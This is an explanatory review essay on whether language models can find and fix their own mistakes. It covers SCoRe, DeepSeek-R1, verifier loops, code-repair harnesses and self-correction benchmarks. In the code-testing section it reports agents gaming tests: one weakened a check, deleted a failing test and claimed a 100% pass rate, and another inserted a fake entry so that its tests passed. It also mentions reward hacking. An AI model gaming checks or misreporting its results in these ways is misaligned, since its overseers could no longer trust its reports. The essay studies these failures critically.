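If two models are each certain of 60 answers on a 100-question exam and 30% confident in the other 40, the one that always guesses should score 72 and the one that answers "I don't know" when unsure should score 60. The guessing model therefore ranks higher on a leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its expected score drops to 44. Kalai and colleagues therefore want established benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in their instructions. They think extra hallucination tests would achieve little while most of the influential benchmarks still reward guessing.

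The arithmetic is correct, but it's less clear how much of today's bluffing it explains, because the argument is about what an ideal test-taker would do. A more direct test would be to train the same model under each grading scheme and compare the results.

### Training a model to correct itself

If models fail to check themselves because nobody trained them to, it should be possible to train them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved each problem, then received a message saying that there might be an error and asking it to correct any it found. The message didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Before this training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

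The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good corrections. The team tried this in two ways. One, called STaR, used cases in which the model had successfully revised a wrong answer. The other paired wrong answers with right ones to make artificial corrections. The table compares both with the team's own method, SCoRe, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards a single answer. "Mended" and "spoiled" are shares of all problems.

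| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Mended | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus examples of leaving right answers alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |
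| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why imitation failed. First, the examples contained mistakes from an earlier state of the model, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. During training, the model got better at correcting the stored answers from that earlier state but worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, the models learned to make few changes or none. When the training data included both artificial corrections and examples of right answers left alone, the model stopped changing its answers, and its first and second attempts both scored 55.0%.

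Reinforcement learning trains the model on its current answers, so the mistakes it learns from aren't outdated. It doesn't prevent the second problem, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct itself or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. When the team tried standard reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second didn't grow.

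SCoRe uses two stages to avoid this. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, and has to learn to change wrong ones. In the second stage both attempts earn reward, with a bonus on the second. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out the penalty for drifting from the original model, is

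$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, an illustrative value, the model receives 3 points for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. In principle, this could train the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then fix it, but there is little sign that it did. First-attempt accuracy rose on MATH. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164.

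Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 percentage points. A second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before the training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share where a wrong answer was corrected rose by only 1.2. After training, more than 85% of wrong first answers were still wrong after the second attempt. The HumanEval result is more encouraging, since a second attempt raised accuracy by 12.2 points after the model had trained on a different set of programming problems.

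Both stages contributed. The gain on MATH was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the best first attempts in the table, but asking for a second attempt lowered the score. That fits the idea that a model learns to revise its answers only if training rewards revision. These were 2024 models, though, and the team trained only one round of correction.

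### How rechecking appeared in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then seemed to contradict this. It reported that a model had begun to recheck its work without being directly rewarded for it. DeepSeek trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. It instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format.

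For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another. An answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in the other answers. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (counting only the reward for accuracy). If answers that include a line such as "wait, let me recheck" are right more often, training makes such lines more common, even though no one labelled them as useful. Answering "I don't know" also gets no reward, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

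R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reflections, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

Kalai and colleagues describe a small case in which such training seems to have removed a supposed limit. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. When asked for the number of Ds, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt told V3 to reply with only the number, which left it no room to work out the answer. But the models share an architecture, and only R1 had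 learned to work around the tokens.

### Did the base model already know how?

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore strengthen a behaviour only if the model already shows it sometimes. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found that it wrote "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a good deal of written reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

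Liu and colleagues also doubt that longer answers show more careful thought. DeepSeek's training formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so it penalises each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token in a 1,000-token one, which favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. R1-Zero rechecked its work more often than its base model did, but answers with rechecking weren't necessarily more accurate.

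Other studies found larger changes during reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2025) reported little checking early in training and clear reflection and backtracking later. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared a small pretrained model with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and found self-reflection in both, but much less often in the pretrained model. These results are compatible with Liu's if training makes a rare behavior common.

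Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. Eighteen reinforcement learning runs started from a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 models acquired the word when developers fine-tuned them on written reasoning from other models. In OLMo-3, whose developers published every training stage, the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to about 4 per thousand tokens during a middle stage that included such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to nearly 13.

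To test whether "wait" reflected error detection, Kou and colleagues gave models the start of a solution, sometimes with an arithmetic error added, and recorded whether an expression such as "wait" or "hmm" followed within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these expressions distinguished wrong steps from right ones better than before, but the model was also more likely to write them overall. For this model at least, training improved error detection rather than only adding a verbal habit. The count of "wait" is weaker evidence about the other models, because a model can check a step without writing the word. One of the 18 runs also produced "wait", mostly in real self-corrections, though Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model had already been exposed to such reasoning.

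The dispute extends to reasoning ability in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) let models attempt each problem $k$ times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when $k$ was small, but fewer when $k$ was large. For example, suppose a trained model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never the rest, while its base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves 5 on average. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 60, but the base model solves more than 99 on average. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models produce good solutions more reliably but adds few that the base model could not find.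 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum.

The training view can hold whether or not a base model checks its own work, since pre-training is also training. But the remedy depends on which is true. If the model never checks its work, a developer may have to supply examples of checking before any reward can strengthen that behavior.

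### The evidence from scale

New models have repeatedly passed tests on which earlier ones failed almost completely. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context, so changing the software around the same model added another 37 points. The developers haven't published enough about these models to show how much of the rest of the improvement came from size, training or changes in architecture.

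*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports a more general measure, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models. This is the average pre-training penalty $-\ln p$ per token on text the model has not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, 0.91 to 40% and 0.76 to 47%. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He attributes such abilities to better prediction, though he says nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which value.

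This is indirect evidence about self-correction. The figures are log-perplexity scores on OpenAI's internal code, and the post acknowledges that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture the benefit of written reasoning, where a reasoning model checks its work. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same data, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* relays a warning from Microsoft's AI chief that different laboratories' scores are not generally comparable.

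In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pre-training and from the move to reasoning models. If so, models learned to check their working then more because of what developers rewarded than because they got better at prediction. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how the score was measured, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

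### Where better training may not help

Sceptics can reply that a higher score needn't mean a more general ability. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting point for such experiments, solved 69.0% of a set of MATH problems when given only the question and 0.0% when the question was placed inside DeepSeek's instruction. Training that started with that instruction could therefore raise the score enormously just by getting the model used to the format. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark. ARC Prize keeps its scoring puzzles private, which makes the answers hard to memorise but doesn't prevent training on similar puzzles. SCoRe's gain on programming problems from another source is better evidence of a general skill than its gain on MATH, where the training and test problems came from the same collection.

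A more basic difficulty is that SCoRe and R1-Zero both needed an answer key or a set of program tests during training. DeepSeek states that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. If a second model scores the work instead, the model in training may find ways to score highly without doing better work (reward hacking). DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. A model could become very good at rechecking algebra but remain poor at noticing that its summary of a meeting left out the main decision. Neither DeepSeek's results nor SCoRe's show whether checking learned in mathematics carries over to such work.

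Some failures have also persisted through several generations of models. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the latest systems still hallucinated, and later tests found a self-correction blind spot, in which models miss errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Persistence alone is only weak evidence against the training view, because most benchmarks still reward guessing. Missing information is a harder case for that view, because no reward can teach a model a birthday that its training data never contained. Training can at best teach the model to abstain or look the date up, and according to Kalai and colleagues, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

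## The view that the limits depend on the feedback and tools around the model

People who hold the third view say a model shouldn't be judged on its own, because correction works when something outside the model supplies a reliable signal and mostly fails otherwise. For example, a model that never learned someone's birthday can still look it up if its harness includes a search tool. Programmers, too, run their code to find bugs they missed when rereading it. A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, which fits this view well. OpenAI says that its harness changed two settings.

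### What the early successes relied on

A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, examined how the published successes of self-correction had come about. Some, like Reflexion and RCI, had used the right answers. Others had started from needlessly bad first attempts. Self-Refine gave the model faulty instructions or examples for some of its first answers, including examples with wrong labels, and gave it proper ones only for the revision. Several studies of toxic text didn't ask for a harmless reply until the second round. RARR searched the web to correct an answer but not to write it. In all these cases, the second answer may be better only because the model received something it should have had from the start.

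With those studies set aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model improved its answers to general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter. It also worked after large-scale fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples, which lends considerable support to the training view. Finally, it worked on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

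The survey identified feedback as the bottleneck, since models could generally revise an answer once they had reliable information about what was wrong with it. It left open whether correction beats simpler uses of the same computing power, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one. Because the survey predates most reasoning models, its negative finding describes earlier models, but its list of unfair comparisons is still useful for evaluating newer claims.

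### Generating candidates and verifying them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has based a system design on the same observation. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model should only suggest plans, and that separate programs called critics should accept or reject them. One critic, VAL, follows a plan action by action and checks that each action is possible and that the last one reaches the goal. If every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan, the system outputs it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be just "try again", a list of all the errors, or a suggested change.

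People help write the rules that the critics apply, but they take no part in the loop. A person who keeps prompting the model until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so every plan the system outputs is correct, though the system may fail to output one. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, this loop of proposing and checking plans raised success to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, success reached only about 10%. The verifier was just as reliable in both versions, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan for the disguised one.

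Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the parts of the loop separately to find out which one matters. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds per problem. The kinds included Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which no two connected points may share a colour.

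| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier replies only "right" or "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Same question up to 15 times, sound verifier picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

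Self-criticism badly hurt performance on graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. More surprisingly, the last row shows that with no feedback, the model did about as well as with detailed criticism, or not much worse, on three of the four tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a reliable filter. Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well, since naming the first error added 27 points over only saying the answer was wrong.

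The last row also shows where the filter stops helping. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of colouring any graph correctly on each independent attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.84^{15}$, or about 93%. The actual figure was 40%. GPT-4 evidently solved some graphs fairly easily and others almost never, and a verifier can't help if the model never proposes a correct answer.

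A better model proposes more correct plans. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) ran the loop with two early reasoning models from OpenAI on 110 hard Blocksworld problems. The larger model, o1-preview, went from solving 24% of the problems to 98% in seven rounds, while o1-mini went from 1% to 10% in four. Both used the same verifier, so nearly all of that difference must come from the models. When planning trips through ten cities, o1-preview rose only from 4% to 15.5%, and the team stopped after four rounds because the bill had reached $535.

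Problems that have a perfect verifier often have a conventional solver too. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every problem in the paper's standard planning dataset in an average of 0.12 seconds each, at practically no cost. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that language models can suggest plans for many problems that nobody has written a solver for, such as planning a holiday from a request in everyday language. When critics checked plans against budgets and similar constraints, o1-preview's success rate on a travel-planning benchmark rose from 10% to 65%.

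Their unqualified claim that language models cannot verify plans is based on models from 2024 and earlier. They also saw no reason to expect useful self-criticism from models unless developers trained them on corrections, and developers have since started doing roughly that.

### Writing, testing and repairing a program

Programming fits this view best because a computer can run the model's code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a failing test as an executable counterexample, a specific input on which the program demonstrably fails. A failing test therefore gives the model much more information than a request to look again.

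Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) built a harness based on this idea in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*. One of their examples is a function that should let a web page redirect visitors only to addresses within example.com.

1. Before any code exists, a testing agent writes two tests from the task description. The functional test expects the function to allow music.example.com. The security test expects it to reject example.com.attacker.com, which belongs to attacker.com.
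2. The coding agent, here Google's Gemma 4, writes the function. Its code takes everything from the last dot onwards (".com") and compares it with ".example.com". The two never match, so it rejects every subdomain.
3. The harness runs the tests. The security test passes, the functional test fails, and the harness sends the failure to the coding agent.
4. The agent rewrites the check so that the address must end in "example.com" with a dot in front.
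5. The harness runs both tests again. It keeps a repair only if one result improves and the other doesn't get worse. Both now pass, so it keeps this one.

A separate set of tests, which the loop never used, confirmed that the repaired function was correct and secure. Across five models and 2,975 programs, the harness kept 291 repairs. According to the separate tests, 71 of them turned a program that was not both correct and secure into one that was, and 11 did the reverse. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model tested, left little for the loop to repair, and its share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 89.4% to 92.1%.

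The 11 failures show what happens when the tests are wrong. One task was to return the output of a standard command that lists a directory's contents. The first program did this correctly, but the generated test wrongly required the list to include the directory's own name. So the coding agent added a line that inserted a made-up entry. Both tests then passed and the harness kept the change.

Incomplete tests do harm that is harder to notice. In another task, the program had to accept certain web header values, and the functional test used only "en-US". The repaired program rejected anything containing a space, including valid values such as "gzip, deflate", and the test didn't catch it. Code can also behave as specified on ordinary inputs and still be open to attack. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 48 tasks with an instruction to verify that its code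 compiled and behaved as specified. On six of the tasks, it wrote insecure code in all five sessions.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a failed test doesn't show whether the fault is in the program, the test, the environment or someone's reading of the requirements. A model with permission to edit the tests can also make the failure disappear by changing them. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent assigned to repair broken tests replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that nearly any value would pass. It deleted another test that it couldn't get to work, then reported a 100% pass rate.

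Al Mamun and Uddin's harness prevents this kind of tampering by freezing the tests before the coding agent starts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes how tests that a model writes alongside faulty code tend to contain the same fault, and writing the tests first helps with this too. Writing them first doesn't help if the testing agent has misunderstood the task, as with the directory listing. When a model writes its own tests, running them provides outside information about what the program does, but the tests still depend on the model's own idea of what the program should do.

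### Managing what the model sees

A harness also controls which text is in the context window. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats the methods for doing this as different rules for choosing which part of the full record to show the model at each step.

Compaction and trimming (dropping old messages or bulky tool results outright) both risk losing details that matter later. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Sub-agents divide the material among several context windows. Each reads its share and returns a short answer, so the main model never has to hold the rest, but it also misses anything a sub-agent leaves out.

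For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added another method to Codex, its coding tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for details it didn't write down, such as a test result from hours ago. The feature was experimental at launch, and this is OpenAI's description rather than a test of how well it works.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that stores a long input as a variable in a Python environment instead of placing it in the model's context window. The harness gives the model only the input's length, its opening and instructions for reading parts of it. The model then writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and call other copies of a model on those pieces. To find which of 1,000 reports mention a recall, it could write a loop that asks one copy about each report and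 collects the answers. The harness also shortens anything the code prints, so the main model's context window fills slowly.

They tested this with GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the inner calls. The scores below are percentages.

| Method | Answering questions from 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling and tallying entries (131,000 tokens) | Comparing pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) |
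|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no inner calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of inner calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The last column is the best evidence here for the third view. GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right, and lack of space doesn't explain this, because the whole input took up only about an eighth of its window. With a different harness and the same weights, it scored 58 or more. The comparison with compaction is less even, because the team had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries to save money. Recursion also isn't essential for answering questions from documents. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent running GPT-5, scored 94.0 on that task when it could read the documents from a file, though it scored only 4.8 on the pairs.

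The method's results also depend heavily on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more syntax errors, scored 23.1 on the pairs with one level of inner calls and slightly less with more levels. On a set of long reasoning problems, the harness raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. With hints about how to divide up the problems, both scores were higher than without the harness. So the harness lets a model split a task into manageable parts, but the model still has to find a sensible way to do it. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help from a harness.

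### Why corrections don't last

None of these methods changes the model's weights, so if a user explains in one session that her company writes dates with the day first, the model may still read 4/7 as 7 April in the next session.

Developers have good reasons to keep the weights frozen during use. Many people share the same weights, so one user's mistaken or malicious correction could affect all the others, and private details could leak between users. Training on new material can also damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

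Memory files are the usual workaround. The model or the harness writes a note such as "this company puts the day first" to a file, and the harness loads the file at the start of the next session or lets the model search it. This works well for facts and preferences, but wrong notes persist too. Each note also either takes up room in the context window or helps only if the model searches for it.

The continual-learning objection is that none of this amounts to learning. A new employee who gets corrected for six months improves in ways she couldn't fully write down, whereas a model with frozen weights carries over only its accumulated notes from one session to the next. If that is right, better harnesses will help with each task but won't produce a system that gets steadily better at a job.

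Zhang and colleagues' results support each side in part. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of working recursively. In the same harness, the trained model outperformed the untrained version by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the training examples, and ran more than three times as fast. The untrained model also had instructions for using the harness, so the training added something that the instructions had not. But putting example runs into GPT-5's prompt greatly improved its results on the tallying task, even when an example came from an unrelated task. Text in the context window can evidently pass on some skill as well as facts.

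Corrections can still reach the weights of a later model. The training data for *InCoder-32B* (2026), a programming model, included failed attempts together with their error messages and the repaired versions. Such examples teach a model to repair code in general, but the developer decides which examples to include, and the user whose date was misread has to wait for the next release at best.

### Tasks without a reliable verifier

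The obvious weakness of the third view is that many tasks have no sound verifier. No program can certify that an essay is persuasive or that a summary kept what mattered. Even for plans, the method in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) guarantees only that its solutions pass the critics' checks. If no critic checks whether the museum is closed on Mondays, a plan to visit it on Monday will pass.

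Kambhampati also warns in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that where nobody can write a sound verifier, people can more easily mistake a language model for a good critic, because nothing exposes its bad criticism. A person can act as the verifier instead, but that doesn't help if they can't tell whether the answer is right.

Using a second model as the judge helps only as much as the judge's accuracy allows. Let $p$ be the share of candidate answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

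$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

A sound verifier accepts no wrong answers, so $f$ is zero and 100% of the accepted answers are right. In Stechly and colleagues' tests on Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79.3% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 5% of the candidates are right, only 29% of the accepted answers will be. Generating more candidates doesn't change that share, because GPT-4 will accept more wrong answers along with the right ones. If 90% of the candidates are right, 98.6% of the accepted answers will be.

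That second figure holds only if the judge is as good at spotting the strong model's few remaining errors as it was with ordinary ones. If the judge learned from similar data, it may share the misconception behind them. Models train on much of the same web text and sometimes on one another's output, as DeepSeek acknowledged about its base model. If two models each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same errors, and the second model then adds only false confidence. A judge from a different developer, or one with a search tool or a code interpreter, should miss fewer of the same errors than another copy of the first model would. Even relabelling a model's own answer as someone else's may change whether it detects a mistake, but that can't supply a fact that neither model has learned.

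## Whether models can find and fix their own mistakes without outside help

The best-known negative result comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In its experiments, a model answered a question, critiqued its own answer, and then used the critique to write a new answer, without being told whether the first was right. On reasoning tasks, the models of the time often failed to improve this way, and sometimes they got worse.

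*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which reuses this procedure for some of its tests, attributes the failure to models' inability to judge their answers reliably. A second attempt lowers accuracy only if the model changes right answers to wrong ones, and a model that can't tell which of its answers are right will change some right ones along with the wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Flash, before their training, scored 11 points lower on its second attempt at MATH problems than on its first. These models are all obsolete, but the results explain why later studies count the right answers that models change to wrong ones as well as the errors they fix.

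### Counting gains and losses

Counting mended and spoiled answers as shares of all questions, as in the SCoRe results, gives the change in accuracy directly:

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = (\text{share turned from wrong to right}) - (\text{share turned from right to wrong})$$

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports both for five models on 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

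| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.00% | 47.75% | 15.50% | 9.75% | 27% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.00% | 42.75% | 7.00% | 3.25% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.00% | 85.07% | 4.00% | 2.93% | 25% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.00% | 34.50% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 20% | 38% |
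| Mistral Large | 27.75% | 26.50% | 8.50% | 9.75% | 12% | 35% |

On a second look, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fixed 62 wrong answers and spoiled 39 correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 51 and spoiled 53, so its accuracy barely changed, even though the outcome was different on 104 of the 400 questions.

Some of these repairs may be luck. Suppose a model picks one of five options at random, then picks at random again when asked to check. It goes from wrong to right on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the questions and from right to wrong on another 16%. Haiku's figures look similar, although a real model probably guesses on only some of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had nearly balanced changes on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it changed 10.6% of answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

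The results were very different on a logic puzzle called SAT (for "satisfiability"). The model receives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and has to choose true or false for every variable so that all the conditions hold. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, so finding one that works can be hard, but checking one only requires going down the list. If A is false and B is true, the example condition fails, and the check identifies exactly which condition to repair.

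On 234 of these puzzles, a second look raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy from 60.7% to 82.9%, and the model changed only one right answer to a wrong one. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, with no right answers changed to wrong ones. Across the five models, the second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. So the model that had reconsidered multiple-choice answers almost at random could check its own answers well when the task supplied a definite test for each one.

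Part of the improvement may come from the prompts. Only the second SAT prompt included an instruction to check the conditions one by one. On the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as "a precise short-answer engine", whereas at the critique stage the model was prompted to examine the reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning for the first time during the critique may be solving the problem properly rather than detecting an error. The study didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computing power, such as taking the most common of several answers.

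It did ask two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate how easy each of 23 kinds of task was to check and how much reasoning it needed. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65 for ease of checking, 0.54 for reasoning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in rank order). Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on puzzles about which neighbour owns what and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Ease of checking explains a good deal of this variation but not all of it, since the neighbour puzzles scored below average for ease of checking and the correlations for individual models were significant only about half the time.

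Without a definite test, a model may also revise just because someone asked it to. In Codenames, a word game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed its clue on 38.4% of turns, and its score rose from 1.89 to 2.07.

### Do elaborate methods do better?

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of asking models to check their answers. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, used about 100 questions from each of seven existing datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models averaged 86.5% with a plain prompt. With Chain-of-Verification, where the model writes and then answers questions that test its own answer, the average was 92.2%. With Reflexion without external tools, it was 67.6%.

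A much simpler prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step and involved no revision, scored 92.0% on the same problems. Nearly all of Chain-of-Verification's gain on this dataset was therefore achievable without self-correction. However, the step-by-step prompt reduced scores on the harder MATH problems and on programming, where Chain-of-Verification improved them.

The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine (repeated rounds of critique and rewriting) raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. These gains call for caution because the starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. This suggests that many first answers failed for some reason other than bad reasoning, such as the wrong format. Some of the gains given in the paper's text also differ from those in its main table.

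Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed and spoiled answers with Chain-of-Verification. It fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled only 7.5% of right ones, which they present as a success. Whether it is one depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

- On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine several facts, Claude's first answers were 88.3% right. It fixed 52.1% of wrong answers, which would gain 11.7% × 0.521 = 6.1 points, and spoiled 6.7% of right ones, which would lose 88.3% × 0.067 = 5.9 points. The net gain is 0.2 points.
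- On GPQA its first answers were 32.3% right. With 31.6% of wrong answers fixed and 8.1% of right ones spoiled, it would gain almost 19 points.

Claude checked answers from several models, so this calculation is rough and the experiment isn't purely a test of self-correction.

### Are stronger models worse at fixing their errors?

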